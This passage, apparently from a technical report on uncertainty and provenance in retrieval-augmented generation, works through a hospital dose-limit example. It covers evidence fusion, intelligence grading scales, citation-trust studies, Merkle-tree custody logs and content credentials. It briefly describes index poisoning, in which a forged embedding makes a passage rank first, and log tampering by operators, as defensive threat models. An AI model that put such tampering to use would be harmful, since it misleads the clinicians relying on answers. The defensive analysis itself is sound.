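On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of the system's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, the best rival tested. When sources conflicted, the system acknowledged the disagreement without wrongly settling on one answer in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. The researchers call this "conflict resolution", though it doesn't require the system to work out which source is right. The system also declined to answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with 25.1%.

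Under the formula, uncertainty falls with each passage that agrees. Suppose the protocol, the newsletter and the AI-written summary each give 40 mg with a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The uncertainty is 0.2 with one passage, 0.04 with two and 0.008 with three. If the newsletter and the summary are copies, this added confidence is unjustified.

Now suppose the store also contains an official notice that gives 20 mg, with the same belief of 0.8. Under the published formula and default settings, the outcome depends on the order in which the method combines the four passages:

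| Order | Belief in 40 mg | Belief in 20 mg | Uncertainty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 40 mg passage, then the notice | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Explains the disagreement |
| Three 40 mg passages, then the notice | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.48 | Explains the disagreement |
| The notice, then three 40 mg passages | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Answers "40 mg" directly |

The last row is the worst case for the pharmacist. If the search ranks the official notice first, each later copy reduces the conflict, and the system never mentions that the notice gives a different figure. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all passages as equally reliable, and they leave credibility and provenance to future work. Merging known copies before combining passages would prevent this failure.

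### When every source repeats one error

Copied errors should affect the other methods too, although none of the experiments above tested this. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition makes models more likely to favour a claim, so extra copies of an error would probably make sampled answers agree more and lower the measured uncertainty. In R²C, if each reworded search returned another copy of the same mistake, twenty-five different documents would give ten identical answers and a confidence of 1.

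FRANQ's comparison with the model's memory offers some protection if the model learned the correct answer in training. But if it learned the same error, both halves of the formula would raise the wrong answer's score. SURE-RAG would find several passages that support the wrong answer. It should register a correct passage among them as conflict, but removing the conflict feature barely changed its test results, so those results give little reason to rely on that feature.

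Passage utility, by contrast, uses only the highest score, so ten identical passages give no more confidence than one. But the method would not show that the ten passages have one origin.

### Four doubts and the available benchmarks

The table compares the methods on doubts about a source's authenticity, integrity and reliability, and about whether the model used it for the answer.

| Method | Authenticity | Integrity | Reliability | Use |
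|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and answer consistency | No | No | No | No |
| Correction based on the axioms | No | No | Assumes the passages are correct | One version compares word probabilities with and without passages |
| FRANQ | No | Only if the model remembers the original fact | As an average, through calibration | Checks support and infers memory when support is missing |
| Passage utility | No | No | Predicts whether a passage leads to a right answer | Tests passages singly in training, not in the final answer |
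| R²C | No | No | No, though new searches may find a conflict | Checks support in some runs |
| SURE-RAG | No | No | No, though it can register conflict | Checks support only |
| RA-RAG | No | No | Yes, from agreement between sources | No |
| EvidentialRAG | No | No | No, though it measures conflict | No |

The last column is weak because a passage can support a claim without being used to produce it, as the earlier tests of passage use showed. Those tests could run alongside any of these methods.

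The first column is empty partly because the benchmarks do not label documents as genuine or forged. Standard question sets such as PopQA supply correct answers. Fadeeva and colleagues' long-answer data labels whether each claim is true and whether the passages imply it, and Qiu and colleagues' cases label whether the evidence is sufficient. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tests RAG systems on conflicting evidence from sources of varying credibility, which is a matter of reliability. A method that detected forgeries perfectly would therefore score no higher on these benchmarks unless the forgeries also contained errors.

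The passages that GPT-4o rewrote come closest to a test of integrity, because the researchers knew which ones it had changed. They scored the methods on whether the final answer was true, but they could have checked whether each method flagged the altered passages.

A test of authenticity would need forgeries that state the truth, like the memo that correctly gives 40 mg, and genuine documents that are wrong, like the newsletter with the misread table. It would also need outside records of each document's origin, because Kawada and Kellis proved that a perfect forgery can't be detected from the text alone.

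## Telling the reader what is doubtful about a source

Even a system with good records of where its documents came from must explain what is doubtful about them in words a pharmacist can use in the middle of a shift. Intelligence agencies have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s, because their analysts pass on reports from informants of varying honesty to readers who can't question the informants. Several of the agencies' practices would suit a retrieval system, though some research on how well they work is discouraging.

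### A letter for the source and a number for the information

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a code that NATO still uses. Analysts grade the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
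| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The hospital's genuine newsletter, which gives the wrong limit, might be rated B5, and the forged memo, which gives the right limit, might be rated E1. A single trust score could hide this difference.

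But the code has no grade for authenticity. The letter reflects a source's past record, so a memo forged in the chief pharmacist's name would get the pharmacist's A until somebody spotted the forgery. The number can also mislead if a careless grader gives the pharmacist's 40 mg a 1, "confirmed by other sources", because the newsletter and the AI-written summary agree with the protocol.

Analysts are supposed to grade a source and its information separately, but in practice the two grades usually match. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about 15% of the time when grading the source and 49% of the time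 when grading the information, and a flow chart designed to guide them did not help.

Reliable sources tend to send true reports, so matching grades are not necessarily mistakes. But if three-quarters of all ratings are B2, the rating does little to help a reader choose between reports.

Samet's own experiment tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated the two grades as independent. When they estimated how likely a report was to be true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain interpreted the grades fairly consistently, but the probabilities attached to the same grade varied widely between captains.

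Samet therefore suggested replacing the code with a single probability that a report is true, which would take the source's reliability into account. This would settle what each grade means, but it would also remove the reason for the doubt, which the pharmacist needs in order to know what to check.

More recent experiments suggest that readers can tell the grades apart if they are asked the right question. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and then 175 members of the public, to rate hypothetical information from its grades alone. The analysts considered A5 information (completely reliable source, improbable content) more *trustworthy* than E1 information but less likely to be *accurate*. The public also found A5 more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

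In both groups, people who rated information as more accurate were more likely to say they would use it. Trustworthiness ratings did little to improve predictions based on accuracy ratings alone. A "trust score" beside "40 mg" might therefore make readers think about the source but have little effect on whether they use the figure.

An earlier study found that analysts gave less consistent ratings when the two grades disagreed, which would be a reason not to show both. Kelly and colleagues scored consistency differently and found that their analysts' ratings were least consistent when the grades matched.

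### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules for expressing uncertainty in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment. It gives each of seven grades of likelihood a fixed percentage range. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

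Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under these rules, a system that had calculated a probability of 0.909 might tell the pharmacist: "The limit is very likely 40 mg per day. Confidence in this estimate is low because the hospital has traced only eight files like this scan."

ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name the signs that would change it. These requirements are probably more useful to the pharmacist than the scales, because they would lead the system to mention the missing signature page and to add that an entry in the hospital's register would remove most of the doubt.

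The agencies have had trouble with these scales. According to a 2019 critique (National Intelligence University, 2024), the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence, so readers can't tell what the confidence level adds. In its example, an analyst says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because an analyst with such weak grounds should not be almost certain. Agencies also defined the levels differently, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

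The probability of 0.909 already allows for the chance that the scan is not the protocol in force. If the retrieval system also reports low confidence "because the scan is unsigned", the pharmacist may lower that probability again for the same reason. The confidence statement should instead describe how much the estimate might change, as the statement about the eight traced files does.

### Describing the source in words

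A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), calls for a *source descriptor*. This is a short account of whatever affects the quality of one source, such as its completeness, age, motives, access to the facts or possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a *source summary statement* about all the sources together, covering which matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

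Two of its rules would change the pharmacist's answer. A citation should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, which here would be the protocol. Material that only adds background should go in a separate list, with a reason for including it. The newsletter and the summary would belong in that list, if anywhere, and would no longer look like confirmation. ODNI also warns against exhaustive lists of sources.

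These rules came before chatbots, but in December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also covers services powered by AI.

*Trusting Sources and Machines*, a Virginia Tech project, applies ICD 203 to RAG. It explores how a system could express uncertainty about the provenance and reliability of retrieved documents, as well as confidence in the language model's synthesis of them. Separating the two is useful because they call for different checks. The pharmacist can resolve a doubt about the synthesis by reading the scan, but has to make a phone call to resolve a doubt about the scan itself. The project's January 2026 abstract reports no results, so it doesn't show whether analysts do better with such a system.

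### What citations do to readers

Most RAG systems offer readers only citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In the study, 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants were given citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others were given random pages from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

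Ding and colleagues report that citations raised people's trust in answers even when the citations were random, though less than relevant citations did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, which suggests that the pharmacist's two redundant citations may do little extra harm. But participants saw only numerals unless they moved the mouse over them, and three named hospital documents might be more persuasive.

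ChatGPT wrote each answer before software searched the web for pages that matched it. The cited pages could not have influenced the answers, so none of the relevant citations was faithful in the sense used here. They still increased readers' trust in the answers, although the experiment did not set out to study this flaw.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%, by moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't. People may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result, so it doesn't show that checking reduces trust. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

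A pharmacist with a patient waiting has more at stake than someone asking a chatbot idle questions for two dollars, and would presumably check the sources more often. Still, readers can see that a signature page is missing only if they open the scan. If most readers don't open it, the answer itself has to mention the missing page.

### When readers see more detail

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed display in *PaperTrail*. Their interface splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims match a claim in the papers, along with the evidence the papers give. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Such a display could show the pharmacist a footnote about kidney disease that was missing from the answer.

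Twenty-six NASA researchers, most with many years of experience, each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary citation display that showed the source text when they clicked on a sentence. The study measured reliance by how much of the draft remained after editing, with 1 meaning they changed nothing.

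| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. The researchers trusted the model less but kept just as much of its text. Those who trusted the model more also edited less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but the correlation was only 0.06 with PaperTrail.

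Time pressure explains part of this. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. One said, "I did not have to actually read any of the papers." The measure of reliance is also crude, because it counts the words people changed, whether or not they fixed any errors. Someone who corrected one wrong number would score as relying on the draft almost completely. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behavior.

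Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that more information about sources will make readers more careful. The final sample may have been unusually attentive, since Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 other participants, including some who rushed through without using the interface. The display showed participants reasons for doubt but left them to work out what to do next, with four technical papers to read and little time.

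### Three answers to the pharmacist

The pharmacist's system could answer in several ways. Many current systems would give something like this:

> 40 mg per day. Sources: Hospital Protocol, page 3; staff newsletter; summary of staff newsletter.

This answer does not mention that a page is missing or that the documents giving the 40 mg figure probably took it from the same source, so the pharmacist has no reason to call and check. The figure may well be right, and at 15 words the answer is quick to read. A short answer citing one document would be best if the store held a complete, signed protocol that the hospital's register listed as current.

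Adding a confidence figure takes only two more words:

> 40 mg per day. Confidence: 91%. Sources: Hospital Protocol, page 3; staff newsletter; summary of staff newsletter.

The figure is the probability from the earlier worked example, whose inputs were invented. Even if a hospital had measured the inputs properly, the pharmacist would learn only that 40 mg may need checking, not what the other 9% was about. The pharmacist would look at the scan if the OCR software might have misread it, but would ask the drug committee if the protocol might have changed. The figure would have been above 99.9% if the system had mistaken the three documents for independent sources.

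A more specific answer describes the problem and how to resolve it:

> The stored protocol gives a limit of 40 mg per day. The scan has no signature page, and nothing in the store confirms that it is the version in force. The newsletter appears to repeat the protocol's figure, and the summary repeats the newsletter, so neither independently confirms the limit. The drug committee's secretary could confirm which version is in force and what limit it sets.

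This is the most accurate of the three because it makes only claims the system can support. In Puren and colleagues' terms, the scan's figure is "attested" and its status is "undecidable". The statement about the newsletter needs evidence, such as the wrong section number that both documents share. Without any, "may repeat" would be more accurate than "appears to repeat". The last sentence is the most useful, since one call would settle both the version and the dose. A hospital that dispenses drugs overnight should also name a check that doesn't depend on reaching the secretary.

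The drawback is its length. At 67 words, it is more than four times as long as the bare answer, and the NASA researchers' experience suggests that busy people won't use everything on the screen. Following ODNI's rule about citing the most original source would shorten it:

> The stored protocol gives 40 mg per day, but its signature page is missing and nothing in the store confirms that it is in force. The drug committee's secretary should be able to tell you which version is current and what limit it sets.

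This 39-word version can leave out the explanation about copying because it no longer cites the copies, though the pharmacist should be able to open a list of the other documents found. If the pharmacist already knows about the newsletter, or asks whether anything else confirms the figure, the system should explain that the newsletter probably copied it.

### Doubt that readers ignore

One objection is that a system that writes like this will soon put warnings on everything, and readers will learn to skip them or start to distrust sound documents. The agencies' experience supports the first worry, since readers learn little from a "moderate" that appears on most reports. PaperTrail gives some support to the second. It lowered trust in the model, and general suspicion could explain the drop, because the study didn't test whether trust fell more where the model's text was worse. A standing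 warning could also create a liar's dividend by giving anyone who would rather not follow the protocol an excuse to dismiss it.

However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simple, persistent disclaimers changed how much people relied on a model. Marking the words a model was unsure of also reduced overreliance, but it often slowed readers down and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. A general disclaimer may therefore make people more cautious overall, but the pharmacist still can't tell from it which of two protocols to question.

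A warning should have a specific ground, as a challenge would under draft Rule 901(c), and should tell the reader what to do about it. Requiring a specific ground greatly reduces the number of warnings. Suppose the store holds 1,000 scanned protocols, of which 900 are authentic and in force. A standing warning would appear on all 1,000 and be justified for 100. If the system instead warned only when a scan lacked a register number, it would give far fewer warnings. At the rates in the earlier example, 5% of the 900 good scans and 70% of the other 100 lack one, so the system would give 115 warnings, of which 70, or 61%, would be justified.

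This leaves 30 bad scans without a warning, and readers who are used to specific warnings may take silence to mean that a document has passed every check. A few words about what the system checked would help. "Listed as current in the hospital register today" is a good reason to rely on a protocol. "Has a register number" is a weaker one, because a forger can copy a number and an outdated protocol may still have its old one. "Verified" would be worse than either, because readers couldn't tell what had been checked.

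Before it answers, the system should also run any check it can, such as looking up the register. It should then mention only the doubts that it can't resolve and that could change what the reader does. For example, it should mention a missing signature page if the document sets a dose limit, but it doesn't need to if the document is a canteen menu.

None of these experiments tested whether readers act on a specific doubt with a suggested check. PaperTrail shows that they may not act on detailed information, but one phone call is much less work than checking a draft against four papers. A hospital could test this by giving pharmacists the bare, percentage and specific answers at random in a simulation where some protocols are out of date. It should count both needless calls about current protocols and calls that pharmacists failed to make about outdated ones, because wording that makes people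 phone about every document is no better than a standing warning.

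## Records that let an outsider trace a passage

An inspector checking what the pharmacist's system reported about its sources needs records that the model didn't write. Software can easily keep such records, but it is harder to make them convincing to someone who doesn't trust the hospital.

### A custody record for the 40 mg protocol

Suppose a clerk uploads the scanned protocol on 5 March, and the pharmacist asks about the limit on 3 June. A full custody record would have at least six kinds of entry.

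| Step | What the software records | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Upload, 5 March | Hash of the file, time, clerk's account, original folder | Whether the file in the store is the one the clerk uploaded |
| Text extraction | Hashes of the scan and the text, OCR program and version, signature of the person who ran or checked it | Whether "40" is in the scan or came from the OCR program |
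| Cutting into passages | Hash of each passage, with its page and character positions | What came before and after the passage |
| Indexing | Index version, embedding model, list of passages | Whether the system could have found a newer protocol |
| Search, 3 June | Query, index version, passages returned, in order | What the search found and how it ranked it |
| Answer, 3 June | Exact prompt, model version, settings, answer, citations | Which passages the model received |

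The inspector traces the citation back to a passage, then to characters 2,140–2,310 of the extracted text, and then to page 3 of the scan. If page 3 reads 20 mg and the extracted text reads 40 mg, the OCR program made the error. The inspector can also use the upload entry to check the missing signature page. If the file that matches the hash from 5 March already lacks the page, nobody removed it from the store afterwards.

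The search entry has to list the passages themselves, since Sulpovar and colleagues found that repeating a search can return different documents.

A protocol that replaces another needs two dates. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that systems that retrieve law should store both when a rule takes effect and when the official system recorded it. Suppose the drug committee lowered the limit from 40 mg to 20 mg, effective 1 June, but the clerk didn't upload the new protocol until 5 June. On 3 June the limit in force was 20 mg, but the newest protocol in the store still gave 40 mg. With both dates, the inspector can see that the search worked and the upload was late.

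### One hash for many documents

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the software computed the original hash, which is why US courts accept it for authenticating copies. It does not show who made the file or whether its contents are true. The hash will also stop matching after harmless changes, such as saving a PDF in a newer format.

A hospital with a million passages wouldn't want to publish a million hashes. A *Merkle tree* combines them into one. For the protocol, the newsletter, the AI-written summary and a circular, the software first computes a hash of each document, h₁ to h₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

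h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two codes end to end. Changing one character in any of the four documents changes the root.

To prove that the protocol was in the collection, the hospital gives the inspector the protocol, h₂ and h₃₄. The inspector computes h₁, then h₁₂, then the root, and compares it with the root the hospital published in June. The inspector doesn't need to see the other three documents. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof, so proving that a passage was in a collection of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *VCT* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to chatbot conversations, contrasts this with a plain chain of hashes, where the proof grows in proportion to the number of entries.

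An ordinary Merkle tree can't easily prove that something was absent. To prove that the store held no notice lowering the limit, the hospital has to disclose the whole list of documents or use a sorted tree, in which an inspector can see that nothing lies between two neighbouring entries.

Each passage's hash needs to cover the document's identifier and the passage's position as well as the text. Otherwise, someone could take "maximum 40 mg daily" from last year's protocol and present it, with a valid hash, as part of this year's. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a similar method for verifying recordings piece by piece, in which each hash covers the recording's identifier, the piece's position and a fingerprint of the sound.

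*Signed but Steerable* (2026) points out that signing a package of passages and embeddings for a dense index doesn't prove that each embedding was computed from its passage. Someone who prepares the package could give the newsletter an embedding that makes it appear first for every question about doses, and the signature would still be valid. An inspector could catch this by recomputing the embeddings from the signed text with the recorded model, allowing for small rounding differences.

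### Logs that the operator cannot quietly rewrite

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that anyone who controls ordinary logs can remove, edit or regenerate them without leaving evidence. The usual remedy is an append-only log, where software can add entries but any change to an old entry is detectable. In the simplest version, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so an edit breaks every later link.

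*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) provides a free software library that records six kinds of event in RAG systems: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision, and human sign-off. Each entry points to the entries it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and list every entry that led to it. Adding an entry took about 22 microseconds in the main test, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. The software detected all 2,000 alterations to the records that Nakrani tried, including edits, deletions, insertions, and changes of order.

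That perfect score follows from the design, and it assumes that the person tampering doesn't repair the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute it. Suppose an administrator changes the 3 June answer from 40 mg to 20 mg after a patient is harmed. At the speed Nakrani measured for long logs, the administrator could rebuild 100,000 entries in about four seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

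The hospital therefore needs evidence that it doesn't control, such as a *trusted timestamp*. Every midnight, the hospital sends the log's latest hash to an independent time-stamping service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The service learns nothing about the log's contents. If the administrator rewrites the entry for 3 June on 10 June, the rebuilt chain will no longer match the hash timestamped at the end of 3 June. The timestamp proves that the log existed in that form by midnight, but not that the entry was unchanged earlier that day or that the protocol is genuine.

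A dishonest hospital could also keep two logs, timestamp both and show the inspector the more flattering one. Publishing every root in one public sequence makes this much harder, because outsiders can compare what they have seen. Public logs of website certificates work this way, and their operators can also prove that today's log begins with all of yesterday's. Several institutions can instead hold the record jointly. In the UK's ARCHANGEL project of 2017–2019, archives shared a blockchain, a log that no single member can rewrite alone. Murray and Sternfeld (2026) report in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the project showed promise but needed several institutions with the staff and equipment to run it.

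Each regenerated answer needs its own entry in the record. In *VCT*, regenerating a response adds a branch to the conversation's history and keeps the old response. If the pharmacist's system kept records this way and gave 20 mg at first and 40 mg on a second try, the inspector could see both answers.

None of these measures ensures that the software keeps a complete and accurate log. Sequence numbers can reveal a deleted entry but not one that the software never wrote. A signed receipt for each answer would help, because a pharmacist who holds a receipt with no matching log entry has evidence of the omission.

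### Signatures and content credentials

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly this file. If the drug committee's secretary signs the protocol, the signature gives readers the outside evidence of origin that Kawada and Kellis proved they need.

A valid signature does not show that the content is true, so even the mistaken newsletter could carry one. Rhodes and Kang (2026), who sell a format for signed work documents, acknowledge this in *Beyond the Document* and add that an author's declaration of where the material came from is not a verified history. A thief with the secretary's key could also sign anything until someone cancelled the key. *Signed but Steerable* describes one precaution, which is to let one key add new passages but require several editors' signatures to change existing ones.

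*Content credentials* package signatures with a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of mainly technology companies, maintains the standard. A camera, editing program or archive attaches a signed list of statements about who or what made the file, what edits followed, and which earlier files went into it. A hash ties the list to the file. Google's Pixel 10 phones, Sony cameras and several Adobe programs support the standard at least in part.

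A valid credential on the pharmacist's scan would prove that the holder of a recognised key made those statements about the file and that nobody has altered the statements or the file since. The statements could still be false. A scanner that signs its output would also attach a valid credential to a scan of a forged paper protocol, because it did scan the paper.

Murray and Sternfeld wrote their white paper for a Library of Congress-led group that studies these credentials for libraries, archives and museums. They say archives keep careful histories in their own catalogues, but that history usually doesn't go with a file when someone copies it to a website or social network. A credential can go with the file and record that a named archive made the copy, perhaps with AI-assisted processing. Murray and Sternfeld treat credentials as an addition to archival records and don't expect any single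 standard to solve the problem.

The credential can still get lost. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft guide from a working group of US federal agencies and their partners, calls complete removal the most common form of tampering. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove the credential. Something similar happens whenever a RAG system copies a passage into a prompt, so after that the hospital's own log has to preserve the link to the file.

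FADGI also asks institutions to distinguish information they have verified from information that an identified source merely asserts and information that nobody can independently verify. The pharmacist's system could use the same labels for its statements about the scan. At FADGI's highest level, an institution must show that its checks work but doesn't necessarily need an outside verifier. That may suit a library checking its own collection, but it wouldn't satisfy an inspector who suspects the hospital.

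### A common format for histories

The upload program, the OCR software and the search engine may come from different companies, so their records are easier to join if they share a format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one called PROV in 2013. It describes a history using *entities* (such as files), *activities* (such as an OCR run) and *agents* (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Standard links connect them. For example, the OCR run *used* the scan, and the text *was generated by* the OCR run and *was derived from* the scan.

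These links could solve the pharmacist's counting problem. If the summarising program records that it derived its summary from the newsletter, the system can count the two as one source without comparing their mistakes. The newsletter's editor would have to record the newsletter's link to the protocol by hand, which is less likely to happen.

PROV statements describe a document's history but do not prove that the description is true. Anyone can write one attributing a scan to the drug committee, and Nakrani's comparison of record-keeping tools does not list tamper-evident storage among PROV's design goals. A hospital would need to keep the statements in a protected log and have the responsible people sign them.

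### Proving what the computer ran

Hashes and signatures protect records of a computation but don't show that the computation took place as described. The hospital could log one prompt and give the model another. *Hardware attestation* addresses this. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't normally alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An outsider can compare this hash with the hash of a program that experts have examined.

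An attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip. With a suitable design, it can also tie an answer to the exact prompt and model that produced it. The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's isolation, and a properly attested program will process a forged protocol without warning.

Even a perfect record of the prompt shows only that the model received the protocol. Faizan and Alharthi observe that uncited passages can shape an answer even when every record is sound.

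### What the main vendors offer

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 taxonomy, rates 20 ways of overseeing AI systems in use. It classifies retrieval logging as currently deployable because Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer it. The rating means only that the technology is available to buy. None of the four offers cryptographic provenance for document collections, so a hospital can't get proof from the vendor that its collection was intact.

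The taxonomy also covers 12 kinds of adversary, each combining one of three levels of capability with one of four roles, such as the user or the company that runs the system. It rates retrieval logging as fully adequate against none of them, partly effective against four, inadequate against two and irrelevant to six. One author assigned these ratings. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness scores and agreed on five, so the ratings are informed judgments more than measurements.

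Stronger proofs are further off. Google sells machines with the isolated processing that attestation needs, but its model service doesn't let customers verify that an answer came from one. The taxonomy's estimate is two to three years for this kind of attestation, and five to ten years for certificates that tie each answer to its input and model. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, which lets their own systems detect changes when a customer sends the text back, but an outside inspector can't use those signatures as independent proof.

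A hospital can't count on the vendor still having its logs when an inspector arrives. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days, so the hospital has to build most of the custody record itself.

### Who vouches for the committee

All the records so far concern history and leave quality to the reader. Liu, Che and Li (2026), in *TrustRAG*, add a judgment by experts. Their system, published in August 2026, works as follows:

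1. An organisation registers hashes of each document on a blockchain.
2. Registered experts score the document, from 0 to 10 in the tests. The scores are secret, but each comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the voter is on the register, has not already voted and gave a score within the range, and reveals nothing else.
3. A group of computers adds up the hidden scores. In the prototype there were four, and any three could complete the count.
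4. When a user asks a question, the system ranks documents by a weighted sum of their relevance and their expert score.
5. The answer arrives with a certificate that contains the scores and the hashes needed to check them. Anyone can recompute the ranking.

The added computing time is modest. Creating a vote's proof took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and counting 100 votes took 1.1 seconds. Both steps happen before anyone asks a question. The experiments measured speed and whether the system caught tampering with the count, but not whether the scores lead to better answers.

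Liu and colleagues state that a score reflects endorsement, not truth. Their guarantees also depend on enough of the experts being honest and enough of the counting computers working as specified. The proof shows that a voter is on the register, but somebody has to decide who goes on it. For the pharmacist's protocol, the hospital would probably decide, and it is the organisation under inspection. An outside body such as a pharmacists' regulator could keep the register instead, but the inspector would then have to trust that body's choices.

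The secret ballot protects experts from bribery and retaliation, which matters when a drug company cares about the result. But it also prevents the inspector from learning who approved the protocol, or whether its author gave it a 10. A signature page gives up that protection but names people who can later answer for their decision. For a dosing protocol, named approval seems more useful.

The score could also favour outdated documents. The published formula divides the sum of the experts' scores by the maximum score times the number of experts on the register. If all ten experts gave last year's protocol an 8, its score is 80/100, or 0.8. If only two have scored this year's protocol, and both gave it a 9, its score is 18/100, or 0.18. The old protocol would rank higher until more experts scored the new one, unless relevance made up the difference.

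The TrustRAG certificate lets a client replay the ranking of the documents that the service disclosed, but the service could have left the notice lowering the limit out of that list. Liu and colleagues describe another system, VeriRAG, that proves a search ran correctly over a fixed collection. It took 96 seconds to produce a proof for a 37-gigabyte dataset and 3 seconds to check it, so an inspector could request a proof for a disputed answer even if producing one for every question is too slow. The TrustRAG certificate also contains a hash of the answer, which shows that nobody changed the answer later but doesn't prove that the model wrote it from the disclosed documents.

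### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The hospital could therefore lawfully delete the entry for the pharmacist's question after six months, even if no inspector has seen it.

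High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is a list of uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, emergency patient triage, and parts of policing, migration control and the courts. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The pharmacist's system might belong to the second group if its maker intends it to guide treatment, since that can make software a medical device. A plain search tool for hospital documents probably would not.

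These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require hashes, signatures or a copy outside the operator's control, so a log that the hospital could rewrite in four seconds might comply. It also doesn't require most systems to log the documents they used. It specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must record which database the system searched and who verified the result. Recording both would also be a sensible minimum for a RAG system that gives drug doses.

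### Privacy and storage

A log of exact prompts may contain patients' details, and shows which member of staff asked about which drug and when. Murray and Sternfeld warn that histories that seem harmless today could reveal staff behaviour once someone combines many of them. Publishing only a Merkle root avoids most of these risks, because the hospital can keep the entries private and show the inspector only the relevant ones.

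A hash of short, predictable text can reveal the text. If the hospital published a hash of "40 mg", anyone could hash every plausible dose and see which one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and can give the number to the inspector. If the law later requires the hospital to erase a patient's data, the hospital can delete the prompt and the random number but leave the hash in the log. The chain will still pass its checks, but nobody will be able to reconstruct that answer.

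A Library of Congress list of open questions includes how content credentials could show that a redacted record is authentic. A Merkle tree over the document's passages partly solves this. For example, a hospital can withhold the passage that names a patient, supply that passage's hash, and let an inspector verify the rest against the signed root.

The log takes much less storage than daily copies of the index. If a hospital answers 2,000 questions a day and each entry takes 30 kilobytes, the log grows by about 22 gigabytes a year. The embeddings of a million passages can take about 4 gigabytes, so copying them all every day would take about 1.5 terabytes a year. Storing only the daily changes would take far less space, since most protocols stay the same from one day to the next.

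### Documents that arrive with no history

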